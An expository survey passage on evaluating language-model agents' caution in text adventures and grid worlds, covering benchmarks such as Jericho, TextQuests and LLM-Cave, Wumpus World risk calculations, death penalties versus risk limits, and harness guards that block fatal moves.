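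The best models scored above 95% on TextWorld's generated cooking games but far lower on Jericho's hand-written games. The best Jericho average was 13.4%, by a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without a separate reasoning stage, reached 9.5%. Cui and colleagues stopped every game after 100 steps to save money. A perfect player could have earned 57% of the Jericho points in that time, so the limit explains only part of the low scores. The limit is still a drawback for safety tests, because 100 steps gives hunger or a draining lantern little time to become dangerous.

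Cui and colleagues also list which game collections contain dead ends, states from which the player can no longer succeed. ALFWorld, a set of household chores, has none, so it can't be used to study them. It also prints "Nothing happens" after every kind of failed command, so the agent can't tell a typing error from an impossible action. ScienceWorld, a set of school science tasks, has dead ends, but the player can reset the game at any time, so a test designer would want to disable that command first.

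*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) comes closer to a test with one life. Gerrits used a script to pass text between a browser version of *Zork I* and six chatbot setups, which were Claude Opus 4.5 with and without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 in two settings, and Gemini 3. Gerrits forbade the restart command. A run ended when the character died, the chatbot typed "I give up", the game was complete or the chatbot had made 500 moves. Five runs for each setup with each of two prompts would make 60 runs, but Gerrits reports 40.

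On average, the chatbots earned less than 10% of the game's 350 points. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with about 75. Extended thinking made hardly any difference.

The basic prompt said only that the game was Zork, that the chatbot should reply with commands, and that it shouldn't give up easily. The longer prompt did not improve scores, even though it summarised the original manual, including the commands, the goal of putting treasures in a trophy case, and several dangers. It told the chatbot that it needed a light source, that grues lurk in darkness, and that there was a skilled thief about.

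The experiment can't show that warnings are ineffective, because Gerrits measured points and moves and did not report how often each chatbot died under each prompt. With five runs per setting, only a very large change would have been visible. The longer prompt also encouraged the player to experiment and said that dangerous or strange actions might provide clues, which could offset the warnings. A fair test would add only the warnings and count deaths.

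The transcripts reveal more than the scores. In one run, Claude was lost in a maze and dropped objects, including the lantern, to mark its path. It later entered a dark area without a light. The decision to grade is dropping the lantern in the maze, because a different object would have marked the room just as well.

ChatGPT scored lowest. It often repeated the same few commands for long stretches and kept returning to an empty mailbox, so it didn't get far. The other chatbots advanced further and, as Gerrits notes, were therefore more likely to get killed. Ranking the chatbots by death rate alone might well have made ChatGPT look the safest.

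### When the model has read the walkthrough

People have published solutions to Zork for decades, and a model's training data very probably includes some of them. Cui and colleagues found many references to Zork in the reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before its moves, and they strongly suspect that several models trained on records of play. Gerrits cannot rule this out but thinks the low scores suggest little or no contamination.

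A low score is weak evidence about whether a model has read a game's solution, because the model may have read it and be unable to use it. Another test in TALES, *Simon Says With Memory*, supports this reading. The agent receives a list of commands at the start and has to type them in order. Nine models did this almost perfectly in a 100-step version. When the same models played Zork, all of them earned less than half the points available in the first 100 steps. So they could follow a solution in the prompt but could not reliably recall one from training when they needed it. Some agents did not work out that they needed a light for the grue's dark rooms.

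A model that mentions Zork in its reasoning has recognised the game, but it may not know the solution. In an example from Gerrits, Claude remarked that the maze "has a specific solution" and then proposed to explore it by trial and error. *Low Impact Fruit*, a blog post that introduces another Zork test called zork-bench, expresses surprise that models fail at a game with so many guides online. The surprise depends on assuming that having read a guide is close to being able to follow it.

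An agent's partial knowledge of a game makes its safe behavior hard to interpret. If it lights its lantern before going down to the cellar, it may have inferred the danger from the text or remembered that grues attack in the dark, and the log would look the same either way. An agent that relied on memory will do worse in a new game whose monsters nobody has written about yet. A designer could separate the two explanations by changing a rule, such as making darkness harmless and noise deadly, and putting a clue to the change in the first room. The test is whether the agent still takes precautions against the dark. Regenerating the layout helps less, because it changes only the map and leaves the familiar rules in place.

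Another remedy is to write a new game. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes one with ten rooms in which the player needs three keys to leave a dungeon. The hardest puzzle is a room that rotates when the player turns a crank. According to *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, no model completed the game in the harness during about four months of attempts, until Claude Opus 5 did in 2026. By then the harness had a map, a log of past actions, a diagram of causes and effects, and a step that made the model state and revise its hypotheses.

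This success is more recent than any of the Zork results, and the author wrote the game, so no earlier walkthrough existed. But the author had adjusted the harness the night before, so it isn't clear how much of the success was due to the model. The result is also about solving a puzzle, while a safety test would need hazards and a count of deaths. A private game also has to stay private, because once someone has described its central puzzle online, later models may have read about it.

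### Scoring what the agent does to others

An agent can survive a game by robbing and killing other characters, so some benchmarks label harmful actions and count how often the agent takes them. Jiminy Cricket, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, did this for the 25 Infocom games that TextQuests now uses. MACHIAVELLI followed in 2023 with 134 games in which the player picks from a list of choices instead of typing commands. Both are now mainly of historical interest as tests, but TextQuests still uses the Jiminy Cricket labels for its Harm score.

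The labels attach to actions within a game. As Phan and colleagues describe the scheme, the annotators judged what each action meant morally, and gave those that were harmful to some extent a number for the degree of harm. The standard is "pro tanto" harm, meaning that an action can count as harmful even if there was a good reason for it overall. Killing a troll that blocks the only way forward would presumably count. This differs from a protected list, from which a designer can leave out attackers. When the agent plays, the harness adds up the degrees of all the harmful actions it takes:

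H = Σ (degree of harm of each labelled action)

The benchmark's Harm score is the average of H over the 25 games, and lower is better. Without clues, GPT-5 scored 17.2, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 19.1 and Grok 4 scored 30.4.

A low Harm score doesn't indicate whether an agent survives, because most ways of dying in these games, such as walking into the dark and meeting a grue, harm nobody else. A low score doesn't necessarily reflect restraint either, since an agent that can't find its way out of the first few rooms meets few characters it could hurt. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest Harm score without clues, at 7.4, and also made the least progress, at 4.8%.

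Longer play also raises the total Harm score. When Phan and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro continue without clues from 500 steps to 800, its progress rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%, while its Harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. They recommend dividing the Harm score by the number of steps when episodes differ in length. This adjustment is essential in a game with one life, because dying early would otherwise improve an agent's Harm score.

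The Harm score is most informative when two agents have made similar progress. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 31.2% and 33.9% without clues, so their difference in harm probably reflects how they played. Restores complicate even this comparison, because the formula counts every harmful action the agent takes, which seems to include those it later undoes, whereas a death that the agent undoes affects neither score.

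### Which game for which question

These games test very different things, so the choice depends on what the designer wants to know. The table includes Learn2Play Bench, a benchmark that tests learning from earlier plays.

| What the designer wants to know | Suitable game | What to change or watch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent infer an unseen danger from a clue? | A generated cave such as LLM-Cave, or a custom MiniHack level | Make sure that the clue is enough to identify the danger |
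| Does it act on dangers it already knows about? | NetHack, with a quiz about the same dangers | Log the cause of each death, and mark commands that the harness supplied |
| Does it avoid dead ends? | Boxoban in MiniHack | Record the move that made the puzzle unsolvable, since the score shows only failure |
| Does it keep track of a vital object over hundreds of turns? | *Zork I* in Jericho, with one life | Allow far more than 100 steps, and assume that the model knows the grue |
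| Is it more careful when it cannot undo a death? | TextQuests, with and without the restore command | Count deaths, because progress ignores them |
| Does it rely on rules remembered from training? | A new, unpublished game, or a known one with a changed rule | Keep the game offline, and hold the harness fixed when comparing models |
| Does it harm other characters? | TextQuests, using the Harm score | Compare agents with similar progress, and divide by the number of steps |
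| Does it learn from earlier deaths? | Learn2Play Bench | Keep the memory between episodes, and clear it for a comparison group |

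## Working out where the unseen dangers are

An agent can avoid a pit it has never seen if the rooms around the pit contain enough clues. In a small cave with fixed rules, a grader can calculate exactly what the clues imply and check the agent's inference against that. The usual cave is Wumpus World, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence took from a command-line game of the early 1970s.

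Wumpus World is a 4 × 4 grid of rooms containing gold, bottomless pits and a monster called the Wumpus. Only the player moves, and entering a pit or the Wumpus's room kills the character. Each pit causes a breeze in the rooms next to it, and the Wumpus causes a stench in the rooms next to it. The course notes *World Models* specify that the stench doesn't spread diagonally. A player who feels a breeze therefore knows that at least one neighbouring room has a pit, but not which one.

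### One position in full

Each room is labelled by its column and row. The agent starts in the corner, (1,1), and notices nothing, so both neighbours, (1,2) and (2,1), are safe. It visits them and notices a breeze but no stench in each. The unexplored rooms bordering the ones it has visited are (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1).

The breeze in (1,2) comes from a pit in (2,2) or (1,3), and the breeze in (2,1) comes from a pit in (2,2) or (3,1). So either there is a pit in (2,2), which accounts for both breezes, or there are pits in both (1,3) and (3,1). Five arrangements of pits in these three rooms fit the breezes, and none of the rooms is safe in all five.

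The risks depend on how the game places the pits. In the textbook version, every room except the start has a pit with probability 0.2 (Molloy, *Probabilistic Reasoning*, 2019). Other versions fix the number of pits, so the agent must weight each possible arrangement of pits in the nearby rooms by the number of ways to place the remaining pits in the ten rooms further away.

| Pits among the three rooms | Probability, if each room has a pit with probability 0.2 | Layouts with exactly one pit | Layouts with exactly two | Layouts with exactly three |
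|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) only | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 1 | 10 | 45 |
| (2,2) and (1,3) | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| (2,2) and (3,1) | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| (1,3) and (3,1) | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| All three | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0.232 | 1 | 13 | 76 |
| Risk in (2,2) | 0.200 / 0.232 = 0.86 | 1 | 12/13 = 0.92 | 66/76 = 0.87 |
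| Risk in (1,3) | 0.072 / 0.232 = 0.31 | 0 | 2/13 = 0.15 | 21/76 = 0.28 |

A room's risk is the sum of the rows in which it has a pit, divided by the total of all the rows. By symmetry, (3,1) has the same risk as (1,3). *Details of the wumpus world calculations* (2020), a teaching handout, calculates a weight of 0.072 for the arrangements with a pit in (1,3) and 0.16 for those without, which gives the same risk of 0.31.

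The first column of numbers leaves out the ten distant rooms. Including them would mean checking 2¹³ = 8,192 layouts, and Molloy warns that this number grows exponentially with the size of the cave. The shortcut works because the breezes depend only on the three nearby rooms, and a pit in one room does not affect the chance of a pit in another. Each distant room therefore keeps its 0.2 chance of a pit. The shortcut gives wrong answers if the number of pits is fixed. With exactly two pits, there are 78 ways to place them in the 13 rooms, and 13 of those fit the breezes. One of the two pits is almost certainly in (2,2), so the risk in each distant room falls to 1/13, about 0.08.

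The same two breezes can therefore mean a 31% risk at (1,3), a 15% risk or no risk, depending on how the game places its pits. An agent that doesn't know the placement rule can reason correctly and still misjudge the risk by a factor of two, so a test designer should state the rule in the prompt.

Clues also combine in ways that are easy to get wrong. After a first breeze in (1,2), the risk of a pit is 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.56 in both (2,2) and (1,3). A second breeze, felt in a different room, raises the risk in (2,2) to 0.86 and lowers it in (1,3) to 0.31, even though (1,3) isn't adjacent to that room. The second breeze makes a pit in (2,2) the more likely explanation for the first, so the first breeze is now weaker evidence of a pit in (1,3).

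In some games the clues are unreliable. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) uses a Wumpus World in which the agent's information about breezes and its own position can be wrong unless it scans first. If each breeze report in the example above had a 10% chance of being false, the risk in (2,2) would fall to 0.75 and the risk in (1,3) would rise slightly, to 0.32.

### Ruling out worlds by program

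A simpler kind of belief is a list of the worlds that are still possible, without probabilities. After each clue, the agent crosses out every world in which that clue could not have occurred. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) illustrates this with a cave that has one Wumpus in either (2,3) or (3,2) and another in either (3,4) or (4,3), which makes four possible worlds. Sniffing in (2,2) is useless because both possible rooms for the first Wumpus adjoin it, so there is a stench in all four worlds. Only (3,2) adjoins (3,1), so a sniff in (3,1) cuts the four worlds to two.

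Keeping such a list exact generally takes a lot of computation, since each additional unknown room can double its length. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) replaces the one long list with many short ones. Each short list covers only the hidden facts that influence one clue, which in the paper's Wumpus World means at most six facts, however large the cave is. When two lists overlap, the program removes any entry in one that conflicts with every entry in the other, and repeats this until nothing changes.

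Because this is an approximation, the program sometimes keeps a world that full reasoning would rule out, but it never drops a possible one. Any room it classes as safe is therefore safe, provided the clues are true.

Bonet and Geffner combined the program with a simple rule that sent the agent through safe rooms to the nearest room that might contain the gold. In a thousand games on a 20 × 20 grid with eight pits and eight Wumpuses, the agent found the gold 97.8% of the time and took 0.7 seconds per game. On a 40 × 40 grid where 16% of the rooms were deadly, it succeeded in only 7.3% of games. They then checked every lost game with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The solver proved that the agent had never gathered enough information to solve these games, so the approximation caused none of the losses.

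A conventional program can do this kind of inference about as well as anyone can, in milliseconds, but it stops when it runs out of rooms that are certainly safe. In the two-breeze position, for example, each of the three nearby rooms might have a pit. Listing the possible worlds doesn't distinguish between them, so an agent that insists on certainty stops there. To prefer (1,3) to (2,2), the agent needs the probabilities. It must then decide separately whether a 31% risk is acceptable.

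### Language models in the cave

A program of that kind receives its clues as ready-made facts and has the rules built in. *LLM-Cave* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models do the reasoning themselves. In its version of the cave, the start room and its two neighbours are always safe. The agent moves by naming the coordinates of any unexplored room that borders an explored one. It has one arrow, which kills the Wumpus if fired in the right direction. The agent wins by reaching the gold, but it can also choose to leave, since the gold may be unreachable.

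Every turn, the harness sends the model a block of JSON, a text format with labelled fields. There are eight of them:

- the number of Wumpuses
- the number of pits
- the agent's current position
- the rooms where it noticed neither breeze nor stench
- the rooms with a breeze
- the rooms with a stench
- the unexplored rooms it could enter and the shots it could take, with advice to explore these first once it has confirmed that they are safe
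- what happened to the arrow

Because the agent knows the number of pits, the correct risks here, before adjusting for the Wumpus and the gold, are those calculated with the number of pits fixed.

Li and colleagues ran each setting 150 times, 25 on each of six kinds of board. Three kinds are 3 × 3, with a Wumpus alone, a pit alone or one of each. The other three are 4 × 4, with a Wumpus and one, two or three pits. The agent starts each run with 50 points and has at most 50 steps. It gains 50 points for the gold and 20 for killing the Wumpus. It loses 1 point for each move, 20 for falling into a pit and 30 for meeting the Wumpus.

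These penalties are low. Suppose a room contains either the gold or a pit, and the agent can enter it or leave the cave. Entering gives a better score on average as long as the chance of a pit is below 50/70, or about 71%. An agent that scores well in LLM-Cave may therefore be reckless, and using the game to test caution would require higher penalties.

| Setting | Success rate | Average score | Tokens per run |
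|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 54.3 | 3,258 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a critic | 50.7% | 60.3 | 6,256 |
| o1-mini | 65.3% | 72.1 | 3,896 |
| o1-mini with a carried guess | 78.7% | 82.2 | 6,632 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.0% | 81.3 | 16,171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 74.7 | 41,092 |
| Claude 3.5 | 78.0% | 80.4 | 5,753 |

An agent that left the cave immediately would score about 50, so GPT-4o-mini gained only about four points by exploring.

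Li and colleagues' Chain of Speculation is a written guess about where the pits and the Wumpus are, carried from one turn to the next. On each turn the model writes an analysis, then the guess, then an action. The harness adds the guess to the next turn's observation, and the model revises it when a new clue contradicts it. In their example, the agent has noticed a stench in (1,2) and (2,1), and it guesses that the Wumpus is in (2,2). This guess is certain if there is only one Wumpus, and the same reasoning holds for a single pit.

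The guess raised o1-mini's success rate from 65.3% to 78.7%. With 150 runs per setting, the 95% margin around this 13-point gain runs from about 3 to 23 points, so it is probably real. Tokens per run rose by 70%, the time per step from 32 to 37 seconds and the cost from $0.0015 to $0.0025. (The paper gives both costs per step, though a later passage calls the $0.0015 a cost per run.)

The format is limited because it lists rooms without probabilities. In the two-pit version of the position above, the model must either list (1,3) alongside (2,2), as if the two were equally dangerous, or leave it out, as if it were safe.

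Li and colleagues tried adding a critic to GPT-4o-mini. One call to the model, the planner, proposes an action. A second call receives the same observation, scores its confidence in the proposal from 0 to 1 and may suggest an alternative. The harness carries out the proposal if the score is above 0.7 and the alternative otherwise. The success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.7%, but this gain is much less certain than the other because its margin of error runs from about −5 to 18 points. The time per step roughly doubled, from 4.8 to 10.1 seconds, and so did the cost, from $0.0029 to $0.0054.

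The design does not make the critic's score a probability of survival. Even if it were one, a threshold of 0.7 would allow moves with nearly a 30% chance of death. In the textbook position, moving to (1,3) has a 0.69 chance of survival, so it would just miss the threshold. The harness would then carry out the critic's own suggestion unchecked.

Li and colleagues did not rely on the guess for GPT-4o-mini too. They write that it helped the weaker model less because its first guesses were inaccurate and carried over into later turns. This is plausible, since a wrong guess that comes back with the next observation looks like established fact, and a model that reasoned badly the first time is less likely to notice the error. But they report no results for GPT-4o-mini with the guess alone. In their description of the method, the planner also carries a guess, so the 6.7 points attributed to the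 critic may reflect both techniques.

The paper does not say how often the character died either, although the averages allow an estimate. If deaths had cost o1-mini nothing, its average score without the guess would have been

50 + 0.6533 × 50 + 0.1933 × 20 − 4.87 ≈ 81.7

where 0.1933 is the share of runs in which it killed the Wumpus and 4.87 is its average number of steps. It actually scored 72.1, so deaths cost it about 9.5 points per run. No death costs more than 30, so it died in at least 32% of runs. Since it failed in 35%, nearly all its failures were deaths, and it hardly ever chose to leave. With the guess, the same calculation gives a death rate of at least 21%, which is the whole of its failure rate. (This would mean that the Wumpus caused every death and the pits none, which is odd on such boards, so the actual scoring may differ a little from the published rule.)

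These results are a baseline from old models. GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, and DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. Some of the gold was out of reach, and Li and colleagues did not run an exact player on the same boards, so it is unclear how far 78.7% is from the best possible result.

The harness also made the task easier by collecting every clue since the start, sorting the clues by type and listing the rooms the agent could enter next. In most text games, the model would instead have to find a clue such as the breeze in (1,2) several turns back in the transcript.

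### Losing track of earlier moves

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem while planning a different experiment. They wanted to see how GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, found its way through a maze covered in fog. The agent could see up to three cells away unless a wall blocked its view, and whatever it had seen stayed on the map. Its prompt also included its past positions, its past moves and the whole conversation so far.

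The agent still retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for passages that it had already seen were closed. More reasoning effort didn't help, nor did adding the model's reasoning from earlier turns to the prompt. Arghal and colleagues then tried GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time. It didn't walk into walls but otherwise made the same mistakes. The models' reasoning was almost entirely about the next step from the current cell and rarely mentioned their earlier moves.

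Arghal and colleagues report no error rates, and they dropped the fog from the main study because of these problems. GPT-5.1 is no longer a frontier model, and the maze contained no dangers, so a wasted move only lost time. Still, the observations are consistent with the trouble models had getting back down the cliff in *Wishbringer*, even with the full history in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to mazes, but they didn't test this.

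In a cave with pits, such a lapse can be fatal. Suppose that in the textbook version, the agent is in (2,1) and overlooks the breeze it felt in (1,2). It will put the risk of a pit at 0.56 in (2,2) and 0.2 in (1,3), when the correct figures are 0.86 and 0.31. It still avoids the worst room, though by a smaller margin. A worse mistake is to take the missing clue to mean that (1,2) had no breeze. Then (2,2) seems safe, and the agent walks into a room with an 86% chance of a pit. LLM-Cave guards against this by listing the rooms without a breeze or stench separately, so that the agent can't mistake a room with no record for a room with no clue.

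### Misreading the map

An agent can also have every fact it needs and still be wrong about its own position. Çağatan and Zhao gave language models text grids, including one where a row of lava lies between the agent and the goal. The map is a block of characters, with A for the agent, L for lava and G for the goal. Nothing is hidden, and the models correctly took L to mean lava although the prompt didn't explain it.

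In one episode, GPT-5-mini went down below the lava, moved right until it was past the last lava tile, went up and reached the goal in ten steps. In another, it set out the same way but miscounted the columns. At the fifth step it reasoned that it was "directly underneath the clear gap" when it was still below a lava tile, and it moved up and died.

The successful episode scored 40 and the fatal one −55. If those scores are typical, GPT-5-mini, which averaged −34.1 in this world, reached the goal only about a fifth of the time. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the best of the four models, averaged −6.5, which would mean it reached the goal about half the time. All four models got near-perfect scores in another world, where they had to avoid water, so these failures don't come from a general tendency to ignore danger.

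The study by Arghal and colleagues suggests one possible cause. In their main experiment, where GPT-OSS-20B could see the whole maze, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to reconstruct the map. The reconstruction had about 70% of the cells right and represented walls poorly. On grids of up to 15 × 15, it placed the agent and the goal less than two cells from their true positions on average. That is accurate enough for an agent crossing an open room, but an error of one cell is fatal beside lava.

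On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the blurry map had been accurate. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore come from misreading the map rather than from bad planning. This evidence is indirect, because a probe shows what someone can extract from a model's activations, which the model may not use. Changing the activations in a single layer did not change the model's behaviour.

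A token can cover several characters, so the model may not receive a row of identical symbols as one token per column. Arghal and colleagues formatted their grid so that each cell was exactly one token. Their probe results already come from this format, so better spacing alone won't fix the problem.

Another approach is to describe the grid in words instead of drawing a map. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) gives the agent the coordinates of the grid's corners, and after each move the harness adds a line to the agent's memory with the action and the agent's location before and after it. The agent doesn't have to count columns and can read its route from memory, although it can still fail to use that record.

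The harness can also track where unseen objects are likely to be for the agent. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), a separate component does this on a 6 × 6 map. The agent can ask it what is at a given place or what has been seen so far, and the instructions recommend asking whenever the agent is stuck or uncertain. That advice wouldn't have stopped GPT-5-mini from moving up into the lava, because it wasn't uncertain. For hazards next to the agent, it is safer if the harness includes the facts in every observation, for example "lava directly above you".

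## Choosing an action when a step may be fatal

In the two-breeze position with exactly two pits, room (1,3) has a 2/13 chance of holding a pit, or about 15%. Whether the agent should go in depends on this risk, what it stands to gain, and how bad its designer considers a death.

The payoffs that Li and colleagues use in LLM-Cave make a convenient example. The gold is worth 50 points, falling into a pit costs 20, a move costs 1 and leaving is worth 0. To keep the sum short, suppose that an agent that survives the step has a 50% chance of finding the gold, and leaves if the gold isn't there. If the risk of death is p, the step is worth on average

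−1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 × 50 − p × 20 = 24 − 45p

points. This is more than 0 as long as p is below 24/45, so an agent that only maximises its score accepts up to about a 53% chance of death. At a risk of 2/13, the step is worth about 17 points and the agent goes in. An agent with a 5% limit on the risk of death leaves.

Both agents have the same belief about the cave and reason correctly from it, but they weigh death differently. The cautious agent gives up 17 points on average to avoid a 15% chance of dying. In terms of points, this makes sense only if a death counts as a loss of at least 131 points.

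### Setting the penalty

A designer could try to make the score-maximiser cautious by raising the penalty for death. If the penalty is K and the chance of finding the gold after surviving is g, the agent steps whenever

p < (50g − 1) / (50g + K)

| Penalty for death | Highest risk accepted if g = 10% | If g = 50% | If g = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 53% | 68% |
| 131 | 2.9% | 15% | 25% |
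| 455 | 0.9% | 5% | 8.8% |

In the example, a 5% threshold requires a penalty of 455 points, about nine times the value of the gold. A penalty that seems severe can still be too small. With a penalty of 100 points, twice the value of the gold, the agent would still accept a 19% risk.

The table also shows that no single penalty sets a fixed limit on risk, because the agent accepts more risk when the prize is more likely. That is reasonable if enough reward can make up for a death, as when dying only means a restart. A designer who wants fewer than one episode in twenty to end in death, whatever the prize, needs a separate rule to set that limit.

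A limit alone has the opposite fault, since it adds no extra penalty for risks below it. Suppose a step carries a 4% risk of death and, if the agent survives, a 4% chance of finding the gold. With the original penalty of 20, the step is worth 0.12 points on average, so an agent that maximises its score within a 5% limit takes it. The agent will die about as often as it finds the gold, and the step uses most of the risk allowed for the episode in return for almost no gain. I would use both a penalty large enough to discourage pointless risks and a limit that applies however large the prize is.

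### Between stepping and leaving

Text games usually offer more than these two choices. An agent can look for more information, prepare, retreat or test the danger from a distance, but each of these has a drawback.

Information is worth its cost if

(average value of the best action after the answer) − (value of the best action now) > cost

Information is worth nothing if it would not change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent could spend moves to learn for certain whether (1,3) has a pit. If the room is safe, stepping in is worth 24 points. If it has a pit, the agent leaves with 0. The score-maximiser would have stepped in anyway, so the information helps it only when there is a pit, by saving the 20-point penalty and a wasted move. This is worth 21 × 2/13, or about 3.2 points, so the agent should spend at most three moves finding out. The agent with the 5% limit would otherwise have left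 with 0, so the information is worth 24 × 11/13, or about 20 points, to it.

The gap is wider when the information is unreliable. If the test gives the right answer 90% of the time, a report of "no pit" lowers the risk to 2%, and a report of "pit" raises it to 62%. The score-maximiser gains only 0.9 points on average from this test, less than it loses by making one move. The cautious agent gains 18, because a 2% risk is within its limit. So an agent that rushes past clues may be responding sensibly to a low penalty, and telling it to be more curious would address the wrong problem.

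By the same condition, a cautious agent should stop checking once no likely answer would change its choice, because another look would only use up lamp oil. In the actual two-breeze position, the agent has nothing left to check because it has already visited every room it knows to be safe.

Preparation lowers the risk. Suppose resting for five turns before a fight reduces the chance of death from 15% to 3%, with the same payoffs as the cave. The score-maximiser gains 45 × 0.12 = 5.4 points for five turns, which is barely worth it, but the cautious agent can now accept a fight it would otherwise have refused. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of ready-made NetHack actions that includes resting until healthy, healing, praying and moving to a narrow spot before a fight. Moving to a narrow spot matters in one of the paper's MiniHack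 levels, where monsters surround a character that walks forward carelessly. But preparation has its own risk, because in another level an agent that spends too long in a maze dies of hunger.

Retreat keeps the character alive but doesn't remove the danger. It is most useful when the agent can return better equipped, and it requires a way back. There is no way back from below *Zork*'s trap door, so the agent has to decide whether to go down while it is still in the living room.

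In LLM-Cave, an agent can use its single arrow to test for the Wumpus from a distance. A scream means the Wumpus is dead, and silence means it was not in the line of fire. Either way, the next room in that direction does not contain a live Wumpus, though it may still have a pit. Meeting the Wumpus loses 30 points and killing it earns 20. If the room has no pit and holds the Wumpus with probability w, stepping in has an expected value of 24 − 55w points. Shooting first has an expected value of 23 + 20w, even if a shot deducts a point as a move does. Shooting is therefore better whenever w is above 1/75, or about 1.3%, unless the agent expects to need the arrow more elsewhere.

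In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek R1 killed the Wumpus in 29% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 3%. The researchers don't report how often each model fired, so GPT-4o-mini may have aimed badly or rarely fired.

### Predicting the consequence in words

An agent can write down what it expects to happen before it issues a command. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built an agent that does this every turn. It describes the current state, judges how promising that state is, predicts the result of each of the best candidate actions with a reason, and then chooses one.

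Their main example is a game of Minesweeper on a 5 × 5 board with three mines. Opening a mine loses the game, and each opened cell shows how many of its neighbours, including diagonal ones, are mines. Four cells are still closed: three in a row at the top, in columns 2, 3 and 4, and one in the bottom left corner. The agent reasons as follows:

- A 1 below and to the left of column 2 has only that closed neighbour, so column 2 is a mine.
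- The 1 directly below column 2 touches columns 2 and 3. It already has its mine, so column 3 is safe.
- The 2 directly below column 3 touches all three closed cells, so column 4 must be its second mine.
- A 1 above the bottom left corner touches no other closed cell, so the corner is a mine.

It predicts that opening column 3 wins and that opening any of the others loses, which is correct.

The trained agent, built on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B, won up to 54% of its Minesweeper games. The untrained model won 26%, even though it had the true rules and the trained agent had to work them out. The trained agent won 50% of games on layouts it had not trained on.

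It is unclear how much of this comes from predicting consequences, because Wang and colleagues also trained the model on its wins and losses and had it rewrite its own rulebook every five episodes. Without the rulebook, the model hardly improved. They also tried to train a version that gave only an action, with no reasoning, but its attempts on any given layout all succeeded or all failed, so the training method had nothing to compare. A version that reasons but makes no predictions would have been a more useful comparison.

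In the published prompt, the agent predicts results only for its top two candidate actions. If both are dangerous, the format still leads it to pick the better one without examining a safe third option. It would be better to require a prediction for leaving or retreating every time. Each prediction is also a single outcome, "safe" or "mine", without a probability. This works on the board above, where logic determines whether each cell is safe. In the two-breeze cave, however, the accurate prediction for (1,3) is "15% death", and an agent that has to write one outcome will probably write "safe".

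A prediction can also be wrong because the rules behind it are wrong. The same method produced a rulebook for Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid with holes in it. One rule describes the symbol for a hole as a wall that stops the player, and another describes it as a hazard that ends the game. The agent still reached a 97% success rate, but the first rule would lead it to predict that moving into a hole is harmless.

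### Blocking a command with a guard

A model can predict the result of a command before issuing it, but the prediction may be wrong, or the model may ignore it. A guard in the harness, between the model and the game, can block the command.

In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its own guard for each of 145 text games. Each guard is a short program that reads the board and a proposed move and checks whether the move is legal. If it isn't, the harness prompts the model again with a warning. The system ran each draft of a guard in ten copies of the game, collected up to five failures and had the model rewrite the code, repeating this until every move was legal or time ran out.

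A legal move can be fatal, such as opening a mine in Minesweeper or pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban, and a guard that only checks legality does little to prevent this. In Minesweeper, the guard raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of legal moves from 88.69% to 100%, but the model's average reward rose only from 0.637 to 0.686, over 20 games per version. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort made only legal moves without a guard and averaged 1.000, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's remaining shortfall came mostly from poor choices among legal moves.

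The guards also let some illegal moves through. All 145 reached 100% legal moves in development tests, but when the model itself was playing, 7 of the 16 single-player games that Lou and colleagues examined fell slightly short, the lowest at 96.59%. The development tests probably used moves that the generated code proposed, and a language model makes different mistakes. A designer should test a guard on commands from the model it is meant to check.

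A guard against fatal actions has to estimate risk, and that estimate can be wrong too. In a further experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote code that plays the whole game. For Minesweeper, the code opens any cell it can prove safe and otherwise guesses. To compare guesses, it takes each nearby number, divides the mines still missing by the closed cells around that number, and averages the results. This code averaged 0.940, so the shortcut is good enough for most boards. In the two-breeze cave, however, with each breeze read as one pit among two rooms, the same formula gives all three rooms a risk of 50%, so a guard using it could not tell which room is the most dangerous. With two pits in the cave, the correct risks are 92% for (2,2) and 15% for each of the other two rooms.

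A guard against fatal commands would work in roughly this order:

1. Estimate the command's risk from the agent's current belief.
2. Compare it with what remains of the episode's limit.
3. If the risk is too high, return the command to the model with the reason.
4. Check the replacement in the same way, which LLM-Cave's harness did not do when its critic suggested one.
5. After a few failed attempts, carry out a fallback that the designer has chosen in advance.

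The fallback depends on the game. In the cave, the agent can leave, but in *Zork*, waiting uses up the lantern. The harness should run the guard on every command, because an agent that has to call the guard itself may not do so.

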